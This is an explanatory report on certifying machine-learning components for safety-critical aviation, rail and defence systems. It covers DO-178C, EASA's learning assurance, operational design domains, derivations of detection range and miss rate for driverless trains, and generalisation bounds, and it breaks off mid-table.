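# Assurance methods for trustworthy AI in safety-critical defence and transport systems

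## Why machine learning does not fit established safety certification

Assurance is the use of evidence to justify confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Engineers do this for any safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure could kill or injure people or destroy major property, such as a flight computer, a railway signal or a missile's guidance unit. Over several decades, the aviation, rail and defence industries agreed on how to do this for software that people write line by line.

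In machine learning, a developer collects examples, chooses the form of a mathematical model, and runs a training program that adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The behaviour of the resulting learned component comes from data, whereas the established approval process assumes that a programmer wrote the rules. Aircraft makers, railways, carmakers and armed forces want learned components largely for perception, such as finding a runway or a person on the track in a camera image, because nobody has managed to write adequate rules for these tasks by hand.

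### Terms and parties

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that the requirements and the finished system serve the real need. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, expresses these as two questions: did we build the thing right, and did we build the right thing? A system can pass verification and fail validation, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong because they let one faulty sensor create a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm.

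Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product meets the applicable rules. The amount of evidence it expects depends on the product's integrity level, a grade based on how bad a failure would be. Dstl points out that exposure matters too, so a system that thousands of people use for years needs more assurance than a few machines used briefly.

The developer builds the system and produces the evidence. An independent assessor, who took no part in producing that evidence, examines it. The authority then decides whether to approve the system. For civil aircraft, the authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The operator, such as an airline, a railway or an armed service, must keep the system within its approved conditions and report what goes wrong. In practice the parties overlap.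 The FAA lets approved employees of manufacturers make many findings on its behalf, and a military operator often belongs to the same ministry as the authority that clears its equipment.

### How aircraft software wins approval

Approval starts with the aircraft and reaches the software late. Safety engineers list the ways each function could fail, grade each failure from catastrophic down to no safety effect, and give it a maximum probability per flight hour (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024, *ML meets aerospace*). Luettig, Akhiat and Daw's test case is ADIMA, an experimental system that recognises which light someone has plugged into the aircraft's electronics and then operates it. Mistaking the colour of a light is not dangerous. They grade the failure as major if ADIMA reports a dead emergency light as working, and as catastrophic if it mistakes another device for a light and sends current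 through it, because the device could catch fire. The requirements also depend on what the light is used for, with emergency lighting under level A, the most demanding, and cabin lighting under level D.

The document that turns these levels into work for programmers is DO-178C, which dates from 2011. Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, call it the primary document that EASA, the FAA and Transport Canada use for airborne software. Its levels line up with the failure grades like this:

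| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target for the whole system, per flight hour | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | Every statement, every decision, and each condition's separate effect |
| B | Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | About 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
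| D | Minor | More frequent failures tolerated | No coverage of the code required |
| E | No safety effect | None | DO-178C sets no objectives |

The billion-hour figure applies to the system, not to its software. Hardware wears out at rates engineers can measure, so they can calculate how often a system's hardware will fail. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Software faults, by contrast, are design mistakes, present from the first flight and shared by every identical copy. DO-178C therefore sets no failure rate for software and instead requires stricter development the worse a failure would be.

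Strict certification requires developers to refine the system requirements into high-level software requirements, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. Developers then trace every link in both directions to confirm that code implements each requirement and that each piece of code comes from a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement means either that a requirement is missing or that the program contains something nobody asked for.

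Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code those tests exercised. For example, a line of code might permit reverse thrust only when the wheels bear weight and the throttle is at idle. One test can run the line, but covering the decision takes two, one where reverse thrust is permitted and one where it is not. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, which shows that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. If no test reaches a piece of code, engineers look for a missing test, a missing requirement or an unwanted function.

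*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software certified under this standard. That is true only if "failure" means departing from the requirements, because the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes met its requirements. It is still a remarkable record for verification, and it explains why regulators are slow to loosen the method.

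Railways have a comparable scheme in the European standards EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716 (the successor to EN 50128). The US military uses MIL-STD-882, and the British forces use Defence Standard 00-56.

### What breaks when training replaces programming

A developer can write the top-level requirement for a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image without special difficulty: the network must report the runway's position to within a given number of metres, in stated conditions. The developer would normally write the low-level requirements next, but nobody can describe what a runway looks like in every light and from every angle in enough detail to code from. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) gives pedestrian detection as its example of the same problem.

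A collection of labelled images takes the place of a written specification. Dstl describes training data as a partial expression of requirements. The examples cover only the cases they show, and a wrong label becomes a wrong requirement. If the data set is the specification, nobody can call it wrong, because there is nothing to compare it with. The developer therefore still needs a description that does not come from the data, above all a statement of the operational design domain, meaning the weather, places, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work.

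Machine learning also makes it hard to trace software to its requirements. A trained network consists mostly of numbers called weights, and a typical output depends on a great many of them at once. Training the same network again from a different random start produces different weights, though the behaviour may be almost the same. An engineer can name the requirement behind a line of conventional code, but can say only that a weight's value reduced the error on the training data. EUROCAE and SAE International's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from two bodies that write aviation standards, identifies this as a gap in current certification, because the machine produces the low-level design and nobody can trace it directly to functional needs. Developers can still record which data and which training run produced a model, which helps an investigator reproduce the model but does not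 explain what any part of it does.

The difficulty is the lack of a requirement from which anyone could work out a neural network's output beforehand, rather than randomness in the output. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C assumes the same input will always give the same output, and that neural networks break this assumption. Its example is sampling, the controlled randomness with which some models choose their outputs. The example is a poor guide to aircraft, because the first approvals in both Europe and the United States cover only models whose weights stay fixed after training, and a fixed model without sampling can give the same answer to the same image every time. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, say in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the outputs are neither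 random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also quotes a more useful description from an earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it is no longer informative. In conventional code, behaviour divides at the branches, so an untested branch is a warning. The code that runs a network consists mainly of loops that multiply and add, and a few hundred lines can serve a model with millions of weights. Those weights determine where the network's behaviour divides, and structural coverage does not measure them. Every image passes through all of the code, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. An engineer could reach it with one photograph of a runway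 on a clear day, without testing how the network performs in fog.

Testers also cannot safely infer from one test how a neural network will handle similar inputs. A tester of ordinary code tries a value from the middle of a range and a few at its edges, and lets them stand for the rest, because the code treats the whole range alike. A network has no such ranges. In a simplified example, a detector multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight of size 0.01, positive or negative, and adds up the results. Suppose every pixel shifts by 0.005, which a person would hardly notice, going up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each pixel moves the total by only 0.00005, but together they move it by 5, enough to flip the decision if ordinary scores lie within a few units of the threshold. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move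 the total by about 0.016, so a tester who added random noise to the image would find nothing wrong.

Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many behave roughly like one over small changes to the input. Glare or a dirty lens will seldom line up closely with the weights by chance, but an enemy can design a disturbance that does. This makes the weakness more pressing for military systems than for airliners.

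Two further mismatches get less attention. First, the model on the aircraft may differ slightly from the one the developer trained, because aircraft computers are small and developers often store the weights at lower precision to fit them. Bello and colleagues count this step as part of what the developer must qualify. Second, a learned component, unlike conventional software, has a measured error rate. A detector that is right on 99.9% of images and processes ten images a second makes one mistake every hundred seconds, if the mistakes are evenly spread. Most of them may be harmless, and a well-designed system can average them out or cross-check them. But certification has traditionally accepted strict development in place of a failure rate for software, and that practice is hard to maintain when tests have already measured a failure rate.

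### The industry's own gap analysis

The aviation industry reached much the same diagnosis early. AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, included a section on the certification challenges of machine learning in its *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020). SAE International and EUROCAE had set up a joint committee in 2019. By February 2021 it had more than 500 engineers and researchers, with the FAA and EASA represented, according to Gabreau and colleagues, who held leading posts on it. The committee published its first document, a "statement of concerns", in April 2021. SAE International's catalogue entry, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), lists the document's scope as the software, hardware and system standards for airborne and ground equipment. EUROCAE's entry describes the task as finding out how and why those standards "cannot be reliably used".

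Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the concerns, several of which are described above: specifications that consist of data, broken traceability, gaps in training sets, and unintended behaviour that ordinary tests do not find. The committee added explainability, which involves several problems because a pilot needs a short reason immediately and an accident investigator needs a full record months later. It was also concerned about interfaces where a component with probabilistic outputs feeds conventional equipment designed for definite values.

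The committee's admission that existing rules cannot be used to certify learned components deserves some weight, because the statement's contributors included companies that want to sell such components. However, the statement lists concerns and provides no measurements. It shows that the usual evidence is unavailable or uninformative, but not that learned components are more dangerous. The committee also did not propose abandoning the old standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its conclusion that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own, and the committee's later drafts keep DO-178C in force for the code that runs the model.

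Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and the FAA agreed a method for showing that it complies with existing rules. But the project avoided the requirements that are hardest for machine learning to meet. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a level D function, whose advice the pilot is free to ignore, and at that level DO-178C requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage.

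Progress on a replacement has been slow. In early 2021 the committee planned to issue a first standard for machine learning in 2022. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, and *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of slides from the open-source safety project ELISA, gave it as the end of 2026. The 2025 draft went no higher than level C. An FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still recommended new AI-specific standards.

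Developers offer other kinds of evidence: records of how they chose the data and trained the model, mathematical proofs about its outputs over a defined set of inputs, statistics from tests and simulation, and runtime monitors that watch the component in use and trigger a safe response when it crosses a limit. NASA researchers have catalogued such evidence for fixed neural networks in aircraft. Developers then have to combine the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

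## How operational needs become testable requirements

If a training set cannot serve as its own specification, developers have to derive the requirements for a learned component from the job the system is meant to do. They start with a concept of operations, a plain description of who will use the system, what for, and which tasks people will keep. A hazard analysis lists the ways the system could hurt someone. Developers then set the operational design domain and a performance target, which is how often the system may fail inside that domain. Engineers divide that target among the components and finally work out what data the learned component needs.

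They usually go down this chain more than once. *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), a hazard analysis of automatic train operation from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, updates the hazard list of an earlier project. Engineers on that project worked from version 0.3.0 of a specification that has since reached version 1.0.0.

If a railway runs a driverless regional train at up to 100 km/h on an unfenced line, one hazard is a person on the track ahead. Analysts first ask what already protects that person. Europe's Rail counts existing barriers, such as automatic train protection, before it sets integrity levels. But train protection enforces signals and speed limits and cannot detect a person on the line. Cameras and a neural network would therefore take over the driver's job of watching the track.

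### From braking distance to detection range

To stop before reaching a person, the train must detect them from at least its stopping distance away. That distance is the sum of the distance travelled before the brakes take hold, vt, and the braking distance, v²/2a, where v is the train's speed, t is the delay and a is the deceleration. The figures below use round values, not those of a particular train. They assume a straight, level track, a stationary person and a delay of three seconds, with one second for the detector to confirm the person over several images and two for the brakes to build up. The assumed deceleration is 0.8 m/s² on dry rails and 0.5 m/s² on slippery ones.

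| Speed | Range needed, dry rails | Range needed, slippery rails |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 110 m | 160 m |
| 100 km/h | 570 m | 850 m |
| 160 km/h | 1,370 m | 2,110 m |

At 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), the train covers 83 metres during the delay and another 482 while braking on dry rails. If the operational design domain includes slippery rails, the detector must reach 850 metres unless the railway slows its trains to about 80 km/h on slippery days. Slowing the trains would affect the timetable, so the detector's designers cannot make this decision alone.

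Drivers do not regularly see a person at 570 metres. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects published measurements of how far away people notice things on the track. In German field trials, the median distance was 240 metres for a person by day, 400 metres for a person in a safety jacket, and under 60 metres for either at night. With the same delay and brakes, a driver who notices someone at 240 metres can stop from about 62 km/h. From 100 km/h, the train would still be travelling at about 82 km/h when it reached the person.

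### How many misses are tolerable

The requirement needs an allowed miss rate as well as a range, because the detector will sometimes miss a person well within range. One way to set that rate is to start from an absolute failure rate. Railways grade safety integrity from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest, and SIL 1 permits at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Suppose a train meets a person on the track once in 1,000 operating hours, every miss ends in a collision, and nothing else protects the person. Dividing the SIL 1 limit by the encounter rate gives an allowed miss rate of 1 in 100. SIL 3 is a hundred times stricter, so the allowed miss rate would be 1 in 10,000.

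That figure is for the whole system. If the train carries a camera and a laser scanner, and brakes when either reports a person, each may miss one person in ten, provided that they fail independently. Fog that blinds both in 1% of encounters would use up the entire allowance, leaving no room for other misses. The component target therefore assumes independence, which needs its own evidence. Braking on either report also produces more false alarms, and *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals.

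*safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a set of slides on a German driverless regional train project, translates a target of 1% probability of failure on demand into something testers can measure. It equates that probability with one minus recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles that the detector finds. The two are equal only if the test scenarios resemble the encounters the train will have. A test set full of people in orange jackets on sunny days would overstate the recall to expect in service. Testers also have to count whole encounters rather than single images, because a detector that misses someone in one image will often miss them in the next for the same reason.

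The range also determines what data are needed. A camera with 4,000 pixels across a 20-degree view would show an adult at 570 metres as a figure about 36 pixels tall and 10 wide. Testers would learn little about detection at that range from photographs of people at 50 metres, however many they had. Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing the domain into very small pieces, which they call micro operational design domains, and checking that the training data represent each piece and that the detector works in it. Five kinds of light, five of weather, four distances, three postures and three levels of contrast make 900 combinations, and some of them, such as a person lying down in snow at dusk, rarely appear in ordinary recordings. The method gives testers a list of conditions to check, but it cannot reveal a factor that nobody thought to include.

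### Matching the driver

EU railway law allows three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable: following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly, as in the SIL calculation. The comparison route sets the target at the level of safety the existing system achieves. French engineers call this principle *globalement au moins équivalent*, "globally at least equivalent". "Globally" means a new system may do worse on one point if it does at least as well overall.

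Driverless metros are a poor comparison for an open line because they run in a protected environment, as Thomas and Conrad point out. That leaves the human driver as the reference. Tagiew and Balaji, who work at a German federal rail research centre, argue that the law permits this comparison because it asks for "similar" functions and interfaces rather than identical ones. Experts accept a colour camera as similar to the human eye. For a laser scanner, the developer would need another reference or approach.

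Someone then has to measure how well drivers perform. In *Analysing Railway Accidents*, Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how often drivers prevent a collision, which is difficult because the obstacles that trains stop short of are rarely recorded. They took 611 usable accident records from one European region and assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night or in curves, so that the accident rate in those conditions equals the rate at which obstacles appear. Trains did 41.55% of their running by day on straight track but had only 33.72% of their accidents there. For the same amount of running, that is 28% fewer accidents than in the dark or in curves (95% interval 16% to 40%), a difference they attribute to the driver. Over all conditions, drivers would avoid about 12% of collisions.

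The estimate is rough and could overrate or underrate drivers. It assumes that obstacles are equally common by day and by night, but wild animals are among the most frequent obstacles, and if more of them are about after dark, the method overrates drivers. It also treats track as curved up to a radius of 10 kilometres. Over 500 metres, a curve of that radius deviates only about 3 metres from a straight line, so drivers can probably see round many of these curves, and the method probably underrates them there. Four of the six researchers also work for Futurail, a company that develops driverless trains and would benefit from a low benchmark.

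Experiments also have problems. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 reactions from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube on or near the track. They knew that cubes would appear, whereas a real driver may go a long time without meeting an obstacle. The data also omit how many cubes the drivers missed, which is the number most needed to set a target.

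### Why the published rail targets disagree

Thomas and Conrad found that published safety targets for train perception partly differ. The integrity levels they report range from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. They also report the 1% failure on demand that Zeller gives, and a continuing debate about using the driver as the reference.

Some of this is only a difference in units. SIL 1 and a 1% miss rate are equivalent if a train encounters a person once in 1,000 hours. If it encounters one every 10,000 hours, SIL 1 would permit a miss rate of 10%. Nobody has good figures for how often trains encounter people. The traffic figures that Lahneche and colleagues used imply about one recorded accident per 870 train-hours, but that includes accidents involving animals, trees and thrown stones, so those involving people must be rarer.

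Human error rates can be confused in the same way, because some are given per hour and others per action. Thomas and Conrad mention a simplistic assumption of one driver error per 1,000 hours. Braband, Kinas and colleagues give errors per action in *Tagungsband Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023* (edited by Oetting and Milius, 2023). A driver who has to react to an obstacle once every 1,000 hours, and reacts wrongly one time in 1,000, makes one such error per million hours.

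The sources do differ on which people to count when deriving safety requirements for driverless trains. Braband and colleagues describe ATO-RISK, a German project for which this was one of the main questions. German law forbids trespassing on the track, so the project treated that law as the applicable code of practice and did no explicit risk analysis for trespassers or suicides. It did analyse the risk to playing children, disabled people and someone who slips down a bank. Zeller's slides include trespassers among the people the system must detect. If nine out of ten people on the track were trespassers, leaving them out would make the allowed miss rate ten times higher, although a camera at 570 metres can hardly tell a trespasser from anyone else. Braband and colleagues still ask for the best possible detection of everyone.

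Estimates of driver error also differ between methods. For an obvious obstacle, one method in ATO-RISK gave 1 error per 1,000 actions and another gave between 3 and 9. When the driver must first judge whether an object matters, the second method gave error probabilities of up to one, and the two methods differed by up to two orders of magnitude.

The largest gap comes from the phrase "as good as the driver", which can refer to noticing an obstacle or to stopping before hitting it. Zeller derives the 1% target from that phrase, and 1% is close to the higher estimate for reacting to a plain obstacle. Lahneche and colleagues' figures imply that drivers fail to prevent 72% of collisions even in good visibility. Both figures can be true if drivers nearly always see the person but usually too late. A machine required only to match the collision figure could miss seven visible people in ten, which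 an authority seems unlikely to approve. A machine with a 1% miss rate but a range of 240 metres would meet the target for noticing and still hit people at 82 km/h. An equivalence target needs to state both range and miss rate, but most published targets give a single number.

### Deriving the domain for a neural network

The assumptions about dry rails and level track in the braking calculation belong in the operational design domain. *Definition von ATO-Betriebsbereichen als Grundlage von Testszenarien* (2026), an article on a German research project, includes the infrastructure, the line's surroundings, the operating rules and the weather in the domain of an automated train. For aircraft, EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design domain" for the learned component alone. The car industry uses "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle, which causes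 some confusion.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, worked through both levels for PYCASX, an experimental version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice. They first wrote the concept of operations, including the users and the pilot's role. Then they made a table of the operating conditions the system includes, such as altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, and those it excludes, such as bad weather. Next they split the system into functions and found that only the function that chooses the advice uses a learned component.

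The last step translates the system's conditions into the network's inputs. Vertical advice depends on the height difference between the two aircraft, not their absolute altitude. Each may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the look-ahead time is 60 seconds, so two aircraft heading for the same height can start up to 10,000 feet apart. The domain includes that range, and the training data must cover it. Werner and colleagues also looked for sensor errors, other factors that could change the correct advice, and extra attributes in an existing data set.

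An earlier domain for the same kind of system had six attributes, all describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. The new domain, for horizontal advice, has 16 according to the text, although the table lists 18. The additions include the type of aircraft, how sharply the pilot's own aircraft can turn, the pilot's reaction time and the error of the GPS position. The six-attribute version would have allowed helicopters into the training data, and a runtime monitor that checks only those six attributes could not detect an aircraft that turns too slowly to follow the advice.

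But Werner and colleagues set two of the most interesting additions, pilot reaction time and GPS error, to zero. The zero reaction time is in line with earlier research. At 1,200 knots, the highest closing speed in their domain, the aircraft would come about 3 kilometres closer while a pilot took five seconds to react. Listing the assumption is useful because it lets a reviewer object, but it does not make the assumption safe. The study also did not train a network on the new domain. It tested the method against EASA's objectives, and the method fully met 8 of the 11 requirements considered and partly met the other three. It is still unknown whether the extra detail prevents any collisions.

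### When an enemy chooses the conditions

A railway chooses its route years ahead, surveys it and can keep its trains on it. An armed force may have a few weeks' notice before it operates in a country where nobody has collected training images. The force could restrict the system to familiar places, but then it might not be able to use the system when it needs to.

The PYCASX domain shows how much civil assurance depends on cooperation. It requires every other aircraft to broadcast its position and satellite navigation to work perfectly. Enemy aircraft do not broadcast their positions, and armies routinely jam satellite signals. Without the broadcasts and satellite navigation, the aircraft would have to find the intruder with its own sensors, which is a harder task for a different component.

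An enemy can also undermine any target set as an average. Suppose a detector misses 1% of vehicles overall but half of those under a certain kind of netting in low sun, a combination that makes up 0.5% of the test images. The 1% holds as long as conditions arise by chance, but an enemy who learns about the netting will use it whenever the sun is low, and the miss rate in those attacks becomes 50%. The German field trials indicate how much an enemy could gain by reducing contrast. People detected a rectangle of 0.4 square metres from more than 750 metres away when it had 30% contrast with its background, but from only 240 metres when it had 8%. On a railway, contrast depends on what people happen to be wearing, but in war the enemy chooses it. Military requirements therefore need limits for the worst parts of the domain as well as an average. ATO-RISK offers little help in setting these limits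 because it excluded sabotage.

Requirements must also cover lost communications. A train that loses its link or leaves its operating domain can usually brake and wait, but a vehicle under fire may be in more danger if it stops, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. The requirement must therefore specify what the system does without its operator and for how long. It should also set a time limit for the developer to retrain and retest the system, because an opponent can change camouflage or jamming within weeks.

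Equivalence is hard to use in this setting because accident records from peacetime exercises are weak evidence of how well a crew performs in combat. However, British and US military rules let a responsible official accept a remaining risk when the operational need justifies it, a freedom that civil customers mostly lack.

### The operator's task

A system that leaves part of the job to a person also sets a requirement for that person, even if nobody writes it down. In PYCASX, pilots must decide whether the advice is safe to follow before they fly the manoeuvre, but in this domain they have no time to decide.

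Writing the driver's task as a testable requirement can show that a safety barrier assumed in the hazard analysis does not exist. On many semi-automated trains, the driver stays in the cab and is responsible for safety while the train drives itself. Suppose the hazard analysis counts the driver as a backup for the obstacle detector at 100 km/h. The requirement would then be that the driver "shall notice a person at 570 metres". In the field trials, the median distance was 240 metres, so the driver could make a collision less severe but could seldom prevent it.

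People are also bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. One of the error models in ATO-RISK doubles the error rate for a driver with too little to do, from 5 to 10 errors per 10,000 routine actions. An increase is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the model uses decades-old figures from a method developed in the nuclear industry.

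There is little direct evidence from trains. *Preliminary Safety-Critical Scenario Analysis of Semi-Automated Train Operation* (Sun, Sango and colleagues, 2023) reports that the French railway SNCF had analysed the risks of adding automatic operation to manually driven trains, but only in theory, without checking the results in simulations with people at the controls. The German simulator drivers were watching for cubes they had been told to expect, on routes that took about 35 minutes at most. A test of drivers as supervisors would need to let the automation run without a fault for a couple of hours, make it fail once without warning, and record how many drivers brake and how soon. A requirement could then be, for instance, that 95 out of 100 drivers must brake within four seconds.

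## How data, training and models are controlled in aviation

Once engineers have written requirements for a learned component, they must produce a model that meets them and gather evidence that it does. EASA calls its approach learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence in the component's data, training and resulting model. The agency proposed it because reading a neural network's code reveals almost nothing about how the network will behave. Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback initial regulatory guidance machine learning algorithms aircraft systems* (2021) quotes EASA on the main difficulty, guaranteeing that training on samples "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data".

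In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean set out the steps for developing a machine-learning model in a W shape. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down the left side from requirements to code and up the right side from tests of small units to tests of the whole system. The W joins two Vs. In the first, developers train a model and check it on their own computers. In the second, they put it on the aircraft's hardware and check it again. The conventional software around the model follows an ordinary V.

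The process now forms part of EASA's concept papers, which guide companies until binding rules exist. Issue 02, from March 2024, uses Daedalean's camera system for guiding landings as one of its worked examples. EASA can apply the guidance to a particular project through a certification review item, a document that records what the agency expects of the applicant.

### From requirements to a trained model

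In a hypothetical example, the developer of a runway detector has filmed 250 landings, each for 50 seconds at ten images a second, which gives 125,000 images.

Developers start with the safety assessment and the requirements that the aircraft's designers have allocated to the detector. They turn these into figures for accuracy, range, response time and robustness, and into an operational design domain, and reviewers check both. Developers usually add requirements of their own, and they need to tell the safety engineers about them because they can introduce new failures. For example, if the detector is required to give no answer when its confidence is low, the aircraft could lose guidance in the last seconds of an approach, and the safety assessment has to include that failure.

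The next step is data management, in which the team collects, labels and prepares images to cover the domain. The evidence is mostly records of where each image came from, what instructions the labellers followed, who checked their work, and which version of the data went into which training run. EASA wants the data to be complete, covering every part of the domain, and representative, with conditions in roughly the proportions the aircraft will meet. One data set can rarely be both. If snow falls on 1% of landings, a representative set of 250 landings contains two or three in snow, which is too few to test much. A set with plenty of snow landings exaggerates how common they are. A developer may therefore need one test set for estimating average performance and another for checking rare conditions.

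Testing a network on data from the same set will not reveal a consistent labelling error. For example, a runway 45 metres wide and three kilometres away appears about 52 pixels wide to a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 4,000 pixels across. If the labellers always mark each edge one pixel too far out, the network learns to do the same. A system that estimates distance from the runway's apparent width would then place it about 110 metres too close. The network would still score well because the test images are labelled with the same error.

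Many developers use software to label images, and that software may itself need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it works. According to EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, this depends on how far people rely on the software's output. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if developers use its labels unchecked in a safety-related activity.

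The team then divides the images into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set for the final check. Dividing them by landing, with 200 landings for training, 25 for validation and 25 for testing, is better than dividing them at random. Images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so with a random split almost every test image would closely match a training image, and the network could score well by memorising. Dividing by airport is stricter, and is the fairer test if the aircraft will fly to airports where no images were taken.

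Before training starts, developers choose the type of network, the training software and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and they record their reasons. A model trained with a poor loss function can fail to meet its requirements. For example, if the loss function is the average position error, a single 200-metre error in 1,000 images adds only 0.2 metres to the average, so training may not remove it, even though that error could cause a crash.

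During training, the developer records the settings, the random starting point and the results of each run. Developers are often tempted to train many models and keep the best, and they then need a separate test set because the best model's score is partly luck. For example, if 100 models are each right 97% of the time and the developer compares them on 1,000 independent examples, the best will typically appear to be right about 98.3% of the time by luck alone, provided the models' errors are unrelated.

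Testers use that test set for the first time when they verify the trained model. They measure performance against each requirement in each part of the domain, and add blur, glare and noise to see whether small changes in the image produce large changes in the output. They can prove some properties formally. If the model fails, the developer retrains it and wants to test it again, but after several rounds on the same 25 landings the test set has become a second validation set. The remedy is to film more landings, which is expensive, so a reviewer should ask how many times the team has used the test set.

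### From the workstation to the aircraft

Implementation turns the trained model into an inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. To fit the target hardware, developers often store the weights with 8 bits instead of 32, remove connections that seem to matter little, and convert the model to run on a different chip. They must describe each change and assess its effect on the model's behaviour. Testers can do this by comparing the two models' answers image by image, since average accuracy alone can hide changes. If accuracy falls from 98.0% to 97.9%, the inference model may have only lost 0.1% of the images that the trained model got right, or it may have lost 2% and corrected 1.9% that the trained model got wrong.

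Engineers then repeat the verification on the target hardware, with the real camera and the surrounding software. They get test results for the version that will fly and measure its memory use and response time. Timing is a common problem. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second travels about 17 metres in a quarter of a second, so an answer that was correct when the camera captured the image can be wrong by the time it arrives. The engineers then check the component against its original requirements and hand it to the team that integrates the aircraft's systems.

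The W also includes an independent check of data and learning after the installed model has passed its tests. Someone who did not prepare the data re-examines the data sets, how the data were divided between them, and the training records. By then the developer may have replaced images and changed labels several times, so an early review of the data proves little. A later review has limits too. An assessor who examines 1,000 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% are wrong, but in this example that could still leave up to about 375 wrong labels, possibly all from one airport. An assessor who shares the developer's idea of what matters in an image will also fail to notice what the developer left out.

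### Why theory gives little help with generalisation

A model's generalisation error is its average error on new inputs from the domain, as opposed to its error on the images it learned from. Nobody can measure it exactly, because the new inputs do not exist yet. EASA asks applicants for a quantified upper limit, or bound, and statistical learning theory offers several. One of the simplest is:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

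Here n is the number of independent training examples, N is the number of different models that training could have produced, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. The errors are rates between 0 and 1.

A small network with a million 8-bit weights can take 2 to the power of 8 million possible forms, so ln N is about 5.5 million. With 100,000 training images and δ at 5%, the square root comes to about 5.3. The bound therefore guarantees only that the error rate is no higher than the training error plus 530 percentage points, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing this margin to one percentage point would take about 28 billion independent images.

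The bound is loose because it holds for every network that training could have produced, including those that memorise the images. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can memorise in this way. They gave the images in a standard data set random labels, which the networks learned almost perfectly although there was no pattern to generalise. A useful bound must therefore take account of the actual data or the particular network that training found. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained such an error bound, of about 16%, for a network that distinguished handwritten digits with a measured error of about 3%. Later bounds for digits are much closer to the measured error, but recognising a runway in rain is a harder problem.

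A separate test set avoids most of the difficulty. The developer has fixed the model before the test, so N is 1 and ln N is zero. With the 12,500 images from the 25 test landings, the margin would be 1.1 percentage points. But images from one landing are not independent, and if the developer counts landings instead, n is 25 and the margin is 24 percentage points. Both calculations also assume that the test landings are a fair sample of future ones, which the developer cannot establish with a formula.

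EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for assessing data completeness and representativeness, generalisation, and robustness. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that analyses neural networks. Their test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, inspection of aircraft for damage, and collision avoidance. The project produced methods and recommendations suited to different kinds of data and model, but no single measure with a pass mark that an authority could apply to every application. In Issue 02, EASA had left some of its accepted ways of showing compliance to be completed from MLEAP's results. Without such a measure, an applicant must still argue for its own choice of method, and an authority must have staff who can judge the argument.

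### EASA's AI levels and proposed rules

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. The descriptions below follow EASA's 2026 summary, with invented examples.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
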